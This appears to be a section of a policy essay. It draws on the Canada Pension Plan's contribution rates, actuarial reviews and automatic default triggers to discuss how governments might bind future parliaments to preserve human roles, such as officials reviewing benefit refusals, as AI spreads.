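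The 9.9 per cent rate lasted more than two decades. By the end of 2024 the fund held $651 billion (Office of the Chief Actuary, *33rd Actuarial Report supplementing the Revised 32nd Actuarial Report*, 2026). In 2026 Canada's finance ministers unanimously agreed to lower the rate (Daily Hive, *Canadian paycheques to increase as feds cut contribution rate for major benefit*, 2026). It will fall to 9.5 per cent in January 2027, saving an employee who earns $70,000 about $133 a year (Department of Finance Canada, *Legislation passes to implement measures from the Spring Economic Update 2026*, 2026).

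A present-biased government would also have liked this cut, which will leave the fund 30 per cent smaller in 2100 than it would have been without it. But the chief actuary calculates that the plan needs a contribution rate of only about 9.2 per cent to remain sustainable. The cut therefore looks more like a return on the investment than a raid on it, although it reduces the margin above that rate from about 0.7 to 0.3 percentage points.

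### What could carry over to AI

A government could copy Canada's outside board, gradual increase in contributions and published calculations. All three would suit a fund for workers who lose wages to AI, and could reassure voters who distrust politicians' promises. Shared consent would be harder to copy, because Canada already had that rule, while a government without one would have to persuade its own legislators to limit their power.

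The Canadian board is also designed to protect money rather than influence. Its job was to earn good returns, and the government planned to bar it from holding more than 30 per cent of any company's voting shares. Sanders wants his commission to hold half of each company and use its votes. Politicians would be more tempted to seek control of such a commission than of a board that only invests.

Most importantly, Canadians understood the problem, which had a number (14.2 per cent) and a date (2030), whereas gradual disempowerment has neither. Broadly the same people would also pay into the scheme and later collect from it, and they already valued it.

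Even the pension forecasts were uncertain. In 2018 the minimum sustainable rate was 9.82 per cent, barely below the legal rate, according to the Canada Gazette's *Calculation of Contribution Rates Regulations, 2018* (2018). Two years later Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer judged the plan slightly unsustainable, while the chief actuary judged it sound. The Parliamentary Budget Officer's *Assessing the Sustainability of the Canada Pension Plan* (2021) traces much of the disagreement to assumptions about investment returns. Officials could argue about tenths of a percentage point because they agreed on what to calculate, whereas for AI they would first have to reach that agreement.

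### The danger of binding later governments

Commitments are risky when knowledge changes quickly. A law that required a doctor to interpret every medical scan could lead to avoidable deaths if software alone became more accurate. Later voters might also want something different, and they would have had no say in a bargain made before they could vote.

Levin and colleagues want policies that constrain "our future selves", but they accept that governments can entrench the wrong thing. California's early wind subsidies encouraged cheap turbines that performed badly and strengthened the belief that wind power was unreliable. Germany instead subsidised research into several turbine designs, which left it better prepared when the market grew. A government unsure how to preserve human influence could likewise try different rules in different agencies before choosing one for the whole country.

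Binding later governments can sometimes leave them with more choices. An agency that dismisses its experienced staff cannot quickly get them back, and a parliament that never collected statistics cannot recover the missing years. The case for a commitment is therefore strongest when it preserves something that would be slow or impossible to rebuild and lets later governments decide how to use it. Trained officials and long-running statistics meet this standard, but a permanent ban on AI in medical diagnosis does not. A public stake is harder to judge, because a later government could sell shares it did not want but might be unable to afford them if it had to start buying.

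### Fixed rules, reviews and triggers

Parliament could protect the rule about benefit refusals in several ways.

| Device | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | An official decides every refusal | Could become wasteful or harmful |
| Review clause | Parliament reconsiders the rule every three years | Gives opponents a regular chance to weaken it |
| Trigger | The agency must hire more officials if they catch too few planted errors | Depends on an honest indicator |

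How long a policy with a review clause lasts depends heavily on what happens if legislators do nothing. Suppose a rule lapses unless parliament renews it, and each renewal has a 70 per cent chance of passing. The rule would have a 24 per cent chance of surviving four reviews. If it instead continued unless parliament voted to repeal it, and each repeal vote had a 10 per cent chance of passing, that chance would be 66 per cent. The second default still lets a determined majority correct a mistake, but the policy no longer lapses because legislators are delayed or distracted.

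Canada's pension plan combines all three devices. It has a legal contribution rate, a review every three years, and a trigger that takes effect if the rate is too low and the finance ministers make no recommendation. Contributions then rise by up to 0.2 percentage points a year for three years, and the plan may freeze benefits until the next review, according to ISSA's *Self-sustaining default provisions*. A witness at a committee hearing called this an "autopilot" (openparliament.ca). The default hurts both workers and pensioners, so both have a reason to press ministers for something better. A trigger for AI could work the same way. If officials caught too few errors, the agency might have to hire staff and stop introducing new software, which would give both the treasury and the agency's managers a reason to fix the problem.

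People can also game an indicator. If the agency's managers chose the planted errors, they could pick ones that were easy to spot. If the test counted how often officials overruled the software, managers could tell officials to overrule a few trivial cases. An outside auditor could choose the errors instead and change them every year. A second measure, such as how many refusals tribunals overturn, would also make cheating harder. But an auditor who reported to the minister might face pressure to produce a good result.

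Legislators can change a trigger as easily as any other law. The 2026 bill that lowered Canada's contribution rate also made harmless technical changes to the default provisions to match the new rate. A less careful government could use the same method to disable a trigger shortly before it was due to operate. Canadian provinces would have a chance to object, but in a country without a similar consent rule, a parliamentary majority could repeal the policy and its trigger in a single bill, unless enough applicants, officials and insurers had come to depend on them.
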